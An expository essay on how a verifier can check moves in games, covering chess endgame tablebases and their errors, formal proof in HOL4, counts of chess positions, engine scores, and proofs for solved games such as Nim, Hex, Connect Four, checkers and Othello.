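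Hardware and software can also fail. While building endgame tables for its work on solving checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer's team ran into compiler errors and faults in processors, memory and disks. When the team compared its tables with those from a completely separate computation, it found errors in both sets. A program can also misread an intact table, which is how the checkers program KingsRow lost a drawn game at a world computer championship.

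A second, independent computation is the most practical safeguard. De Man compared his table for four knights against two rooks with Bourzutschky's, and the statistics were identical. However, the longest win for White in this table starts from a position where two knights give check at once, and a reader of the thread noticed that no legal move could have led to it. De Man had also noticed this, but he kept such positions so that his totals would match other people's. Comparing the totals could not have revealed the problem, because both programs counted the impossible position as legal. The entry does no harm to a verifier who looks up positions from real games.

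### Proving a table correct

Joe Hurd (later Leslie-Hurd) instead built a table together with a formal proof that it follows from the laws of chess. He first translated the laws, leaving out pawns and castling, into about 60 definitions in higher-order logic, a formal language for mathematics. For example, the rule that a rook can move to any square on its row or column becomes a requirement that the two squares be different and share a row or column. A separate definition requires the squares between them to be empty. The last definition specifies when a position has a given depth to mate.

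Hurd entered the definitions into HOL4, a theorem prover. Such a program accepts a statement as a theorem only if a small core, typically a few hundred lines of code, has checked every step of the proof. He proved results about whole sets of positions, because a separate proof for each entry would have been far too much work even for a modest table. The first set contains the checkmates, which the prover can confirm directly from the definition of checkmate. The proof for each later set uses the one before it, in the same order as retrograde analysis. To keep the sets manageable, he stored them as *binary decision diagrams*, which represent long lists of yes-or-no facts compactly.

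The result covers every ending with four pieces and no pawns, and its numbers agree with Nalimov's. Leslie-Hurd gives an example with rook against bishop. White's king is on d6, Black's king on b8 and Black's bishop on g8. Moving the rook to f3 forces mate in 29 moves, and every other move draws. HOL4 can prove that the position after this move is lost for Black at the stated depth, and that no win in this ending takes longer than 29 moves.

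A verifier who accepts such a theorem still has to trust the core of the prover and the computer that runs it. He also has to check that the definitions match the rules of chess, but he can compare 60 definitions with the rulebook, whereas he could never read the table. Leslie-Hurd describes this as the general trade-off between testing and formal proof. Testing gives weak evidence about the real program, while a proof gives strong evidence about a mathematical model that may not match the program.

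The method does not extend to the big tables, because the sets of positions compress poorly in this form. There are over three million times as many seven-piece positions as four-piece ones. Hurd and Haworth thought it more promising to prove the generating program correct, but judged this too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure. For the seven-piece tables, the verifier relies on consistency checks, agreement between separate computations and years of use by people who wanted to find mistakes. This is very good evidence, and few players would need more in practice, but it is not the complete check that he could carry out himself with king and rook against king.

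### How experts and engines compare with the exact answers

Tablebases show how far expert judgement can be trusted in positions that nobody can search fully by hand. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz, leading endgame authorities, proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops with a particular defensive set-up. The tables show that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves. Experts also regarded queen and bishop against two rooks as a draw, but the tables proved it a win for the queen's side. Nearly all the composed problems that relied on the old verdict were unsound.

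The tables also make it possible to count mistakes exactly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines an error as a move that worsens the game value for the player who makes it, so no stronger player's opinion is needed. The paper applies this definition to positions with few pieces from databases of millions of recorded games. Amateurs often made errors in these positions, and even the best players in the world had error rates far from negligible.

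One could also test an engine by comparing its move in each position with the table. Matches between engines are a less direct test. In the *Tablebase suggestion* thread, the user Jouni reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. Only one copy could consult the six-piece tables. Each had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. The copy with the tables won 13,853 games, lost 13,671 and drew the rest. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent, its advantage was 1.26 points, with a margin of error of 1.46.

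Perfect knowledge of every six-piece ending therefore made almost no difference to Stockfish's results. Either the engine rarely errs in these endings without the tables, or the endings decide few games, and the match cannot show which. The match also doesn't measure an error rate, since an engine could misplay a rare ending every time and lose hardly any points. The tables contain wins of several hundred moves, far more than any engine can search through during a game. A verifier who needs to be certain about a six-piece position should look it up in the tables, even if an engine that almost never loses has already evaluated it.

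### Checking without understanding

A verifier can confirm a table's move without understanding why it works. This difference between checking and understanding showed up early, in the ending of queen against rook. Players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen wins, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book on how to win with it. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program for this ending that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Nobody had a complete set of rules for playing the ending, so Thompson had the machine work out what to do in each of four million positions and store the moves in a table.

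In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played with the queen against Thompson's machine Belle, which defended with the rook, using the table. He started from a position where perfect play would have won the rook or given mate within 31 moves. After 45 moves he conceded a draw, as DavidMMIX records in *Browne v Belle*, because he could no longer win before the fifty-move rule applied. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Grandmasters still find the ending difficult. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich had a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook and allowed a trick that forced stalemate.

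The first game also shows a weakness in a simpler check, which is to look up only whether each position is won or drawn. White can keep a won position without getting any closer to mate. With king and rook against king, he could slide the rook back and forth between two safe squares, and the verifier would approve every move. To be sure of progress, the verifier must check that the depth to mate keeps falling.

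With more pieces, the tables contain wins that no human player can follow. The longest win with up to six pieces takes 262 moves, and the longest with up to seven takes 549. Many of these wins are draws under the fifty-move rule, so the verifier must know whether the table he is using applies it. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)*, the author recalls telling Kasparov and four of his analysts about six-piece endings that need over 200 accurate moves. Kasparov answered that everyone knew humans could not solve such endings. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the longest wins and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

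Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that programs should do better than this. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) treats intelligibility to the user as a further goal for programs that learn, in addition to making information more accurate or cheaper to deliver. He called the range of programs that people can follow the *human window*. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explain the idea by comparing four ways to program queen against rook:

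| Program | Memory | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the move for each position | Very large | Almost none |
| Search the whole game tree | Very small | Very large |
| Sort positions into types, with a rule giving the move for each type | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sort positions into types, with a short-term goal for each type, and search for a way to reach it | Moderate | Moderate |

A person cannot use the first two, because nobody can memorise four million entries or search the whole tree. Michie also objected that each entry in the table gives a move without showing how it helps to win. Someone who knew nothing about chess could play the ending perfectly by looking up the moves. Van Emden and Vellino compare this player to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives sensible written replies by following instructions. They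 add that lookup works for a small ending but could never work for conversation, because no computer could store a reply to every possible exchange.

The last two programs come closer to how people play. The English grandmaster John Nunn teaches queen against rook as a series of stages. White first drives Black's king towards the edge, then breaks down one defensive line after another until he reaches a position that the French master Philidor published in 1777. From there, White wins the rook. A player can remember the stages and work out the moves within each. Some standard winning lines take a little longer than the table's, but writers prefer them because they are easier to learn.

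## The opening position, where exhaustive checking fails

The second premise is that in large, irregular games no complete proof is short enough for the verifier to check. The starting position of chess is the obvious test. It has 32 pieces, 25 more than the largest complete tablebase covers, and most lines run for dozens of moves before the rules decide the result.

### Counting games and counting positions

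Shannon estimated the size of chess by counting possible lines of play. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 10^3 ways to play a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120, lines. Shannon thought this figure was conservative because players tend to resign before checkmate, while a machine would have to calculate to the end of the game.

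He also counted positions. A machine could play perfectly from a "dictionary" that listed every position with the right move beside it, and he put the number of entries at

64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶), or roughly 10^43.

This is the number of ways to arrange all 32 pieces on the 64 squares. It leaves out every position that comes after a capture, and it includes impossible ones, such as boards with a pawn on White's first row.

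In 2021 the programmer John Tromp made a more careful estimate of the number of legal chess positions, about 4.8 × 10^44. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) explains the method. He numbered a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions that is certain to contain every legal one, then picked two million of them at random. With help from others, above all the programmer Peter Österlund, he found for each position either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5 per cent of the sample was legal, which gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10^44, with a margin of error of 0.03 × 10^44 at 95 per cent confidence.

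The estimate depends on a fairly narrow set of candidates. Österlund points out that if any square could hold any piece or none, there would be about 2 × 10^71 arrangements. Two million random picks from a set that size would almost certainly include no legal position.

Most legal positions would look strange to a chess player. In *On the number of chess positions*, a discussion on Chess.com, Tromp accepts this and adds that it would still be true if he left out positions with promoted pawns. Real games therefore reach only a tiny fraction of legal positions. But a verifier can't ignore a position just because it looks strange, since a proof has to include a reply to every move the opponent could make, including the foolish ones.

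Shannon's count of lines, 10^120, is about 2 × 10^75 times Tromp's count of positions because, as in tic-tac-toe, many lines lead to the same position. The number of lines also grows with the length of the game. It would be 10^300 at 100 moves by each side, while the number of positions would stay the same.

A verifier can work from positions instead of lines only if a position's value doesn't depend on how the game got there. The rule that lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time seems to prevent this, but according to *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), the game value of chess stays the same if the rule is removed or if the second occurrence is already a draw. Because of the fifty-move rule, the verifier would still have to record how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. That could multiply the number of entries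 by about a hundred, which is a small factor compared with the number of possible positions.

### Comparing the counts with a budget

Deep Blue could calculate 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so in a year it could have examined

200,000,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 positions.

Deep Blue would examine about 6.3 × 10^15 positions in a year, about 15 times the 4.24 × 10^14 positions in the seven-piece tablebases. The table below is based on the generous assumption that the verifier has a machine as fast as a million Deep Blues, which would examine 6.3 × 10^21 positions a year.

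| What the verifier examines | Number | Multiple of the seven-piece tablebases | Years on the imagined machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line of play (Shannon) | 10^120 | 2.4 × 10^105 | 1.6 × 10^98 |
| A proof tree, the square root of that | 10^60 | 2.4 × 10^45 | 1.6 × 10^38 |
| Every legal position (Tromp) | 4.8 × 10^44 | 1.1 × 10^30 | 7.6 × 10^22 |

In the uniform tree, perfect advice reduces the number of lines to its square root, here from 10^120 to 10^60. Checking those would still take 10^38 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A proof tree of this size would also have more lines than there are legal positions, so it would repeat the same positions many times. Checking positions instead of lines would be faster, but still far too slow. A table of all legal positions, packed as tightly as the seven-piece tables, would take up about 2 × 10^43 bytes.

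In the uniform model, a verifier with perfect advice could check about 28 plies deep, or 14 moves by each side, in a year on the imagined machine. Shannon estimated that the opening alone lasts about ten moves.

These calculations rule out checking every position, but not a short proof. A proof can skip most of the 4.8 × 10^44 positions because the good moves it contains prevent them from arising. Nobody knows how many positions the smallest proof would contain. If the number were as low as the square root of Tromp's count, about 2.2 × 10^22, the imagined machine would check them all in three and a half years.

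The engine would still have to supply a move in about half of those positions. If it were wrong once in a trillion times, about ten billion of its moves would be wrong. So the second premise holds for chess at present because nobody has a proof small enough to check, although such a proof hasn't been shown to be impossible.

### What an engine's score means

Players routinely consult engines about the opening. If the verifier asks about the advance of White's king's pawn, the engine gives a score in *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn), where a positive score means White is better. It also gives a *principal variation*, the sequence of moves it calculates to be best for both sides.

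*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) describes how the chess engine Stockfish 14 scores a position. The engine runs an alpha-beta search and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Its developers trained the network on a large database of already evaluated positions. From the opening position, the search stops long before the end of the game on nearly every line, so the engine's score depends on the network's learned estimates.

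Every chess position is won, drawn or lost with perfect play, so an engine score of +30 centipawns can't be a game value. For *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) used Stockfish to score about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. About 64 per cent were within 100 centipawns of equality, where a position could easily be a draw or a narrow win.

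The principal variation is not a proof either, because it gives only one reply for Black at each turn. Barthelemy also doubts that most people can follow it. In his model, a player who compares the two best moves picks the better one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ is the difference between their scores and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice. He sets Δ₀ at about 10 centipawns for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If the best move is 20 centipawns better than the next, the expert finds it 88 per cent of the time and the beginner 55 per cent. Over eight plies with the same gap at each, the expert has a 36 per cent chance of getting every move right, and the beginner has less than 1 per cent. These figures come from the formula, and Barthelemy did not test it on players reading engine lines. But they suggest why a beginner gets little from seeing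 the line behind a score.

In some smaller games, researchers can compare engine estimates with proved results. *Othello is Solved* (2023) relied on Edax, an Othello engine, but found no estimated lead large enough to accept safely without proof, though accepting such estimates would have saved a lot of work. The paper suggests that this may be because Edax's evaluations contain systematic and significant errors, especially in positions that rarely occur in real games. A proof has to deal with many such positions.

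Stockfish has had similar trouble. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) uses an adapted version of it to prove that chess on a 5-by-5 board is a draw, and reports positions that the engine evaluates incorrectly. Later versions judge positions much better, but nobody can check their scores against the true values at the start of an ordinary game.

### What a second engine can settle

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one engine correcting another in the opening. The researchers had language models play chess and write programs to help them. In one game, which it lost, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played White and moved its queen to g4 on the third move. A separate copy of Stockfish, at its highest skill setting, scored every move. It rated the queen move as a mistake that worsened White's position by 108 centipawns, a little more than a pawn. The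 model then added the move to a list of moves for its program to avoid. When the same position came up in a later game, the program moved a knight to f3 instead.

Stockfish's score gave the model good reason to prefer the knight move, but it doesn't prove that the queen move loses against perfect play or that the knight move draws. To prove the knight move better, a verifier would need bounds on the game values, which the gap between two estimates doesn't provide. Both moves may well draw. The lost game doesn't settle the question, since White could have made a mistake later.

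A second engine can settle more when the move has a concrete flaw. If Black could force checkmate after the queen move, Stockfish could list the moves and the verifier could check them against the rules without having to trust Stockfish's evaluation.

Small differences are harder to check. Suppose one engine scores the king's pawn advance five centipawns above the queen's pawn advance, and another scores it five centipawns below. The verifier can't tell which is right. Longer searches would still produce only estimates. If the engines agreed, that would be some evidence, but less if they had trained on similar data, because they might then make the same mistakes.

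Even carefully checked positions can remain unproved. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested game positions with repeated engine searches and called the result "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play".

### Is chess a draw?

Most people who have studied the question expect perfect play in chess to end in a draw. Shannon wrote in 1950 that master games suggested a draw. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) still listed the answer as unknown, and nobody has proved one since.

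The main evidence that the opening position is a draw with best play is that stronger players draw more often. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives a draw rate of up to about 65 to 75 per cent among elite players and 95 per cent among top engines. The Spectator reports that 75 per cent of the games in an old 20-game match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. It attributes this to modern players making far fewer mistakes. If White had a forced win, we would expect stronger players to find it more often and White's share of wins to rise. Instead, engines draw so often from the normal starting position that the organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from risky, unbalanced openings.

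The human figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because players can agree to a draw and professionals often prefer safety to a risky attempt to win. Some deliberately repeat moves early on to draw with hardly any play. Engine matches avoid most of these problems, but if the starting position contained a win as long as the longest in the seven-piece tables, every current engine might miss it, and their games would still end in draws.

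A forced win for Black seems very unlikely. In 3,000 games between two copies of Stockfish 8 with different computing resources, White won 341, Black won 103 and 2,556 were draws. But nobody has proved that White can avoid losing.

Shannon showed that if players could pass, it would be easy to prove that White can get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, he plays it. Otherwise he passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. In real chess a player has to move, and in some positions, called *zugzwang*, every move makes things worse. The starting position doesn't look like one of these, but no one has ruled it out.

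### How much skill extra time can buy

A verifier who can't prove that a move is sound can still look for a flaw in it. This takes little skill if he has a search program and enough time to run it. If a move loses a piece within a few plies, even a program that evaluates positions crudely will detect the loss.

Researchers usually measure the benefit of extra search by how much it improves play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports ratings for a neural-network program with different limits on searches per move. It also gives ratings for a much smaller network trained to imitate the full model. The full model's rating at 10,000 searches is calculated from the reported 137-point gain in the last step.

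| Searches per move | Full model (Elo) | Smaller model (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | not given |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Without search, the full model plays at about the level of a club player. With 100,000 searches, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, it is far stronger than any human. Most of the gain comes from the earlier increases in the number of searches. After the last tenfold increase, the model's expected score against the same model with a tenth as many searches was only about 69 per cent.

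The smaller model has less skill, and more searching makes up for only part of the difference. With 100,000 searches, it is still 241 points below the full model with 10,000. If each further tenfold increase added 176 points, the smaller model would need about 230 times as many searches as the full model to catch up. The real ratio would probably be higher, because the gains shrink. The smaller network should need less computation per search, so the ratio in computing time would be lower.

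In tests of Stockfish, the gain also shrinks as the engine gets more time. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making the engine 1 per cent faster adds about 2.1 Elo points when it has ten seconds for a game plus a tenth of a second per move, but 1.43 when it has six times as long. A contributor to the *Stockfish 8* thread put the gain from doubling the time at about 90 points for games of five minutes plus three seconds a move, or an expected score of roughly 63 per cent against the same engine with half the time. The gain varies between engines and time limits, and matches between copies of one engine may exaggerate it.

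Better judgement can also reduce the need for exact knowledge. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results, records that six-piece tablebases added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 8 but only 2.7 to version 15. Much of the drop came when Stockfish adopted neural-network evaluation in version 12.

These ratings don't measure the share of errors that a verifier would catch. A weaker program with a lot of compute should be good at finding short tactical mistakes, but much worse at finding mistakes whose consequences appear beyond its search depth.

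### A language model that wrote its own engine

Singh and colleagues' experiment includes a clear case of a weak player using computation to make up for poor play. The language models' weights, the numbers they had learned in training, did not change during the experiment. After each round of 16 training games, a model could revise a library of programs and notes for later rounds. It also received Stockfish's assessment of its moves. The researchers then tested it in games it would never review.

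GPT-5.6 Sol began with an empty library and chose each move by hand. In one test game, it played Black against Stockfish at skill level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. On move 11, it put its queen on d7 after very little reasoning and without running any search. The move lost a pawn and then a knight, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost the game. In the next round of revisions, it wrote a chess engine. Seventeen rounds later, a revised version of that engine chose every move, again as Black against skill level 8, and checkmated Stockfish on move 42.

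According to its notes, the model had missed captures, left major pieces undefended and allowed checkmate in one in its early games. These mistakes all show up within a few plies, so a simple search can find them. In the moves the researchers published, the engine looked only four or five plies ahead. A separate test rejected any move that allowed immediate checkmate, unless every move did. The engine examined 80,000 positions for each of its last moves, while Stockfish was limited to 20,000 per move. The model had therefore made up for some of its lack of skill by searching more positions, although Stockfish was also playing well below full strength.

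Its score rose from almost zero to 36.9 per cent of the possible points in the harder series of test games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which also wrote its own engine, rose from 37.5 to 73.3 per cent. Gains against a stronger setting of Stockfish were generally smaller or less consistent. The researchers caution that they did not separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of the extra computing the models used to study their games and write programs.

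Engines did not catch every mistake. For the models that used their programs on almost every move, 83 to 99 per cent of the remaining identified failures happened while a relevant program or note was in use. Some failures had a simpler cause. GPT-5.5 wrote notes and code to stop itself from taking a certain pawn with its knight early in the game, because the opponent could take the knight back. But its program first consulted a list of prepared opening moves, which included the capture. In a final-round game, the program played the capture before running any checks, and GPT-5.5 lost.

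## Large games with short proofs

Some games have far more lines of play than chess, yet a verifier can check a move in them by hand because a general fact about the positions replaces the search. The second premise, that large, irregular games have no proof short enough to check, therefore depends heavily on the games' irregularity, not just their size.

### Nim

In Nim, two players face several piles of matches. On each turn a player takes any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To see who is winning, write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the 1s in each column. Call the position *balanced* if every column has an even number of 1s. (Programmers would say that the exclusive-or of the pile sizes is zero.) A player who leaves a balanced position can always win, for three reasons:

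- The final position, with no matches left, is balanced, and the player who left it has won.
- Every move from a balanced position unbalances it. The move changes one pile, so at least one binary digit of that pile changes, and the number of 1s in that column becomes odd.
- From every unbalanced position, some move restores the balance. Find the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s and pick a pile that has a 1 there. Then flip that pile's digit in every odd column. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the new number is smaller and the player can reach it by taking matches.

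A player who has left a balanced position can therefore do so again after every reply, until he takes the last match.

Suppose the piles hold 900, 700 and 500 matches, and an engine proposes taking 188 from the last pile, which leaves 312. The verifier writes down the new position:

```
900   1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
700   1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
312   0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
```

Every column has two 1s or none, so the move wins. The check takes a few seconds once the numbers are in binary. More than 10^574 lines of play can follow this move, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10^120 for chess. These three piles allow only about 198 million positions, which a computer could list. Twenty piles of 999 matches would allow 10^60 positions, more than in chess, and the verifier would have to add up twenty rows instead of three.

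Anyone who knows the rule can also find the winning moves, so he has no need of a stronger player's advice.

### Hex

A short proof of a position's value may not help to check a move. In Hex, players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and the other tries to connect the left and right edges. Stones never move, and a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws.

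Since Hex has no draws, one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player could place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if he had moved second. If the strategy called for a cell where he already had a stone, he would place a stone on any other cell. An extra stone never does harm in Hex, so he would win too. The players cannot both win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. Mathematicians call this a *strategy-stealing argument*.

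The argument works on boards of every size, but it doesn't identify a single winning move. Even on a board of four cells, the choice of first move matters:

```
 A   B
   C   D
```

On a two-by-two Hex board with cells A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, B and C touch, but A and D do not. The first player has to connect the top row to the bottom row. If he starts on B, he wins, because he can finish on C or D and his opponent can block only one of them. If he starts on A, he loses, because his opponent can take C and then connect left to right through B or D. The strategy-stealing argument proves that the first player has a winning strategy, but it doesn't show which of these openings to play.

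On a large board, a verifier could use the strategy-stealing argument to reject a claim that the second player wins from the start. The argument would not help the verifier decide whether to accept a particular first move that an engine proposed. Shannon's proof that White could at least draw in chess if passing were legal has the same limitation.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of knowledge about a game. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when we know the result of perfect play from the start but no strategy that achieves it, as with Hex on large boards. It is *weakly solved* when we also know such a strategy, and *strongly solved* when we know the value of every position that can arise.

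### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column, and the first player to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988 and found that the player who moves first can force a win.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the value of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory, and the resulting table takes 89.6 gigabytes. Of the seven possible first moves, the one in the centre column wins, two draw, and four lose.

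A proof about the starting position needs far fewer positions. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, used exact values to put the best move first in every position. An alpha-beta search then needed to examine 96,450,672 positions, about one in 47,000.

Some positions in Connect Four have a much shorter proof than any search could give. Suppose it is Red's turn and every column has an even number of empty squares. Red must then play on an odd row, counting from the bottom. Yellow can always reply directly above Red's disc, and so gets every empty square on the even rows. If each possible line of four either contains a yellow disc or includes one of those empty squares, Red can never win. The verifier only has to check the board's 69 possible lines of four.

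The players could fill the twenty empty squares, four in each of five columns, in about 306 billion orders. A proof tree in which Yellow always plays directly above Red's last move has up to 113,400 lines, and the 69 checks make it unnecessary to follow any of them.

Allis called this strategy *Claimeven*. daily.dev's *WeakC4, or Distilling an Emergent Object* describes a recent solution that extends the idea. Its author, who goes by 2swap, found a small tree of opening moves that always ends in positions where a fixed list of priorities determines the winner's remaining moves. The program does not search during a game. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* puts the solution's size at about 150 kilobytes.

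A verifier can rely on such a rule only if it has been proved. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish rules that guarantee a result, which need a proof, from rules that are merely useful in general. "Take the centre" is a useful rule in many games, but it doesn't show that a move wins.

The stored solution can also be small if the verifier does some computing. In the Hacker News discussion *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, Tromp writes that he stores the values of roughly 68,000 positions, each eight plies from the start, in 12 kilobytes. With this table, his program finds the best move in any position within seconds. Without it, the program can still solve the whole game in under two and a half minutes on a single processor core from 2013, so a verifier who distrusts the table can recompute it.

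### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to store or search completely. Schaeffer and colleagues worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end to prove that it is a draw.

"Checkers Is Solved" uses endgame tables, built by working backwards, that cover every position with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly and most lines of play soon reach a position in the tables.

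The forward search started from the opening. A program called the manager kept a tree of the unfinished proof and picked out the positions that would advance it most. To do this, it estimated how many further positions each branch would need at minimum before its value was proved. It then sent each chosen position to a solver:

1. The solver first ran Chinook, the team's checkers program, usually for about 15 seconds. Chinook looked 17 to 23 plies ahead, and its search sometimes proved a win or a loss.
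2. If Chinook found no proof, a second program designed for proving results searched for another 100 seconds.
3. Whenever a line reached ten pieces, the solver took the exact value from the endgame tables.
4. The manager added the result to its tree. If the value was still unproved, it used Chinook's estimate to decide how urgently to return to the position.

The manager at first treated a position as won if Chinook estimated a large advantage, which kept it from working on unlikely branches too early. Once it had a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and filled in the missing parts, repeating this until the proof contained no estimates. A poor estimate could therefore waste time but could not make the final result wrong.

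The complete proof would have taken up tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the top of the tree, about 10 million positions. A verifier who follows a line to the end of the stored part has to run the solver again, which takes about two minutes. The verifier also needs the 237 gigabytes of endgame tables.

Othello has no small endgames of this kind because discs stay on the board. According to *Othello is Solved*, the proof instead worked forward in two stages. Takizawa first selected 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose values would together prove that the game is a draw. He then broke these down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified version of the engine Edax searched each of them to the end.

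The three games compare as follows.

| | Connect Four | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^28 |
| Positions examined | all | 3.9 × 10^13 in tables and about 10^14 by search | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| What was proved | the value of every position | the value of the start, and of every position with up to ten pieces | the value of the start |
| Result from the start | first player wins | draw | draw |
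| Stored proof | 89.6 gigabytes | about 10^7 positions, plus 237 gigabytes of tables | results for 1.5 × 10^9 positions; file size not stated |
| Independent checks | several of the result; partial for the full table | parts of the computation | none reported in the paper |

The Connect Four result has the best independent support. Separate programs have reached the same result since 1988, and Böck's table agrees with an earlier partial solution. For checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues report that others verified some of the computations and that no errors turned up when the main lines were compared with human analysis. Takizawa has published the data and programs for Othello, so others can repeat the calculation.

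Both teams argue that a stray error would probably not change the result. In checkers, a wrong value 40 plies from the start would have to affect every position on the way back to the opening to do so. This is a good reason to trust the draw, but it is less reassuring to a verifier checking a move close to the wrong value.

A weak solution also leaves many positions uncovered. If a player makes a losing mistake in checkers, the proof tree may not show how the opponent can win, because proving the draw didn't require it. The Othello program has the same gap. If a verifier joins a game after both players have made mistakes, the proof may not include the position.

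Takizawa's later paper defines an intermediate level, *semi-strongly solved*, which covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player has made no mistakes. He reached this level for 6-by-6 Othello. A program that plays perfectly in these positions needs a table of about 97 million entries. Verifying the table requires another 42.9 billion positions, over 400 times as many, because the verifier also has to see why the rejected moves are no better.

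### A forced mate and a fortress

Even in chess, some positions with many pieces have very short proofs. The position below has 24 pieces, and it is White's turn. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's, with N for knight.

```
8   r . . r . . . k
7   p b . . . . p p
6   . q n p . . . .
5   . . p . p . N .
4   . . Q . . . . .
3   . . P . . . . .
2   P P . . . P P P
1   R . B . R . K .
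    a b c d e f g h
```

An engine proposes moving the knight to f7 and claims a forced mate. The complete proof is:

```
Knight to f7, check
  King to g8 (the only legal reply)
    Knight to h6, check from both knight and queen
      King to f8:  queen to f7, mate
      King to h8:  queen to g8, check
        Rook takes queen (the only legal reply):  knight to f7, mate
```

In the uniform model, a proof of this depth would have 42,875 lines. This proof has two, because every white move is a check and Black almost never has a choice. Most of the other pieces are not involved.

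Forcing moves can shorten the proof for a whole game. In Go-Moku, players place stones on a grid, usually 15 by 15, and try to get five in a row. The grid allows up to 3^225, or about 10^107, arrangements of stones, far more than the number of legal chess positions. Yet Allis weakly solved the game, proving that the first player wins. A player with four in a row threatens to win on the next turn, so the opponent has to block. A series of such threats leaves very few replies to examine. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of choosing correct moves separately from the size of the search space, and they class Go-Moku as a game where correct moves are easy to choose.

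In a *fortress*, one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. No forcing moves limit how long play can continue, but the verifier may still see the result at a glance:

```
8   . . . . k . . .
7   . . r . . r . .
6   . . . . . . . .
5   p . p . p . p .
4   P p P p P p P p
3   . P . P . P . P
2   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . K . . .
    a b c d e f g h
```

Black has two extra rooks, but every pawn is blocked, and Black's own pawns keep the rooks from going down any column. The black king can't get through either, because White's pawns guard every gap. White can move his king between e1 and d1 for the rest of the game and ignore any rook that Black offers him. This proves that White can hold a draw, however many moves Black makes.

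A search that counts material at the end of each line would wrongly favor Black, because Shannon's formula puts Black ten points ahead as long as both rooks remain on the board. The search would have to run for 100 plies to reach the draw under the fifty-move rule. Although the number of lines makes the problem look hopeless, a program that listed positions instead could settle it quickly, because fewer than 300,000 can arise if White leaves the rooks alone. The argument for the draw is even shorter than that list.

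The verifier still has to check his reasoning. Replacing one of Black's rooks with a light-squared bishop would barely change how the fortress looks, but it would let Black break through. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishop could go to b5 and take the pawn on c4. Even if White recaptured, Black could push a pawn through the gap. A player who merely recognised the pattern could miss this. To be sure the fortress holds, he has to check each kind of piece and confirm that it cannot cross.

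### Size and irregularity

The length of the shortest proof that the verifier can follow limits an exhaustive check. The size of the search space is a good guide to this length only when no regularity shortens the proof. In the Nim example, a few lines of argument replace more than 10^574 lines of play. In the mating attack, forced replies reduce the proof to two lines. In checkers, the capture rule leads most lines of play to positions in the endgame tables.

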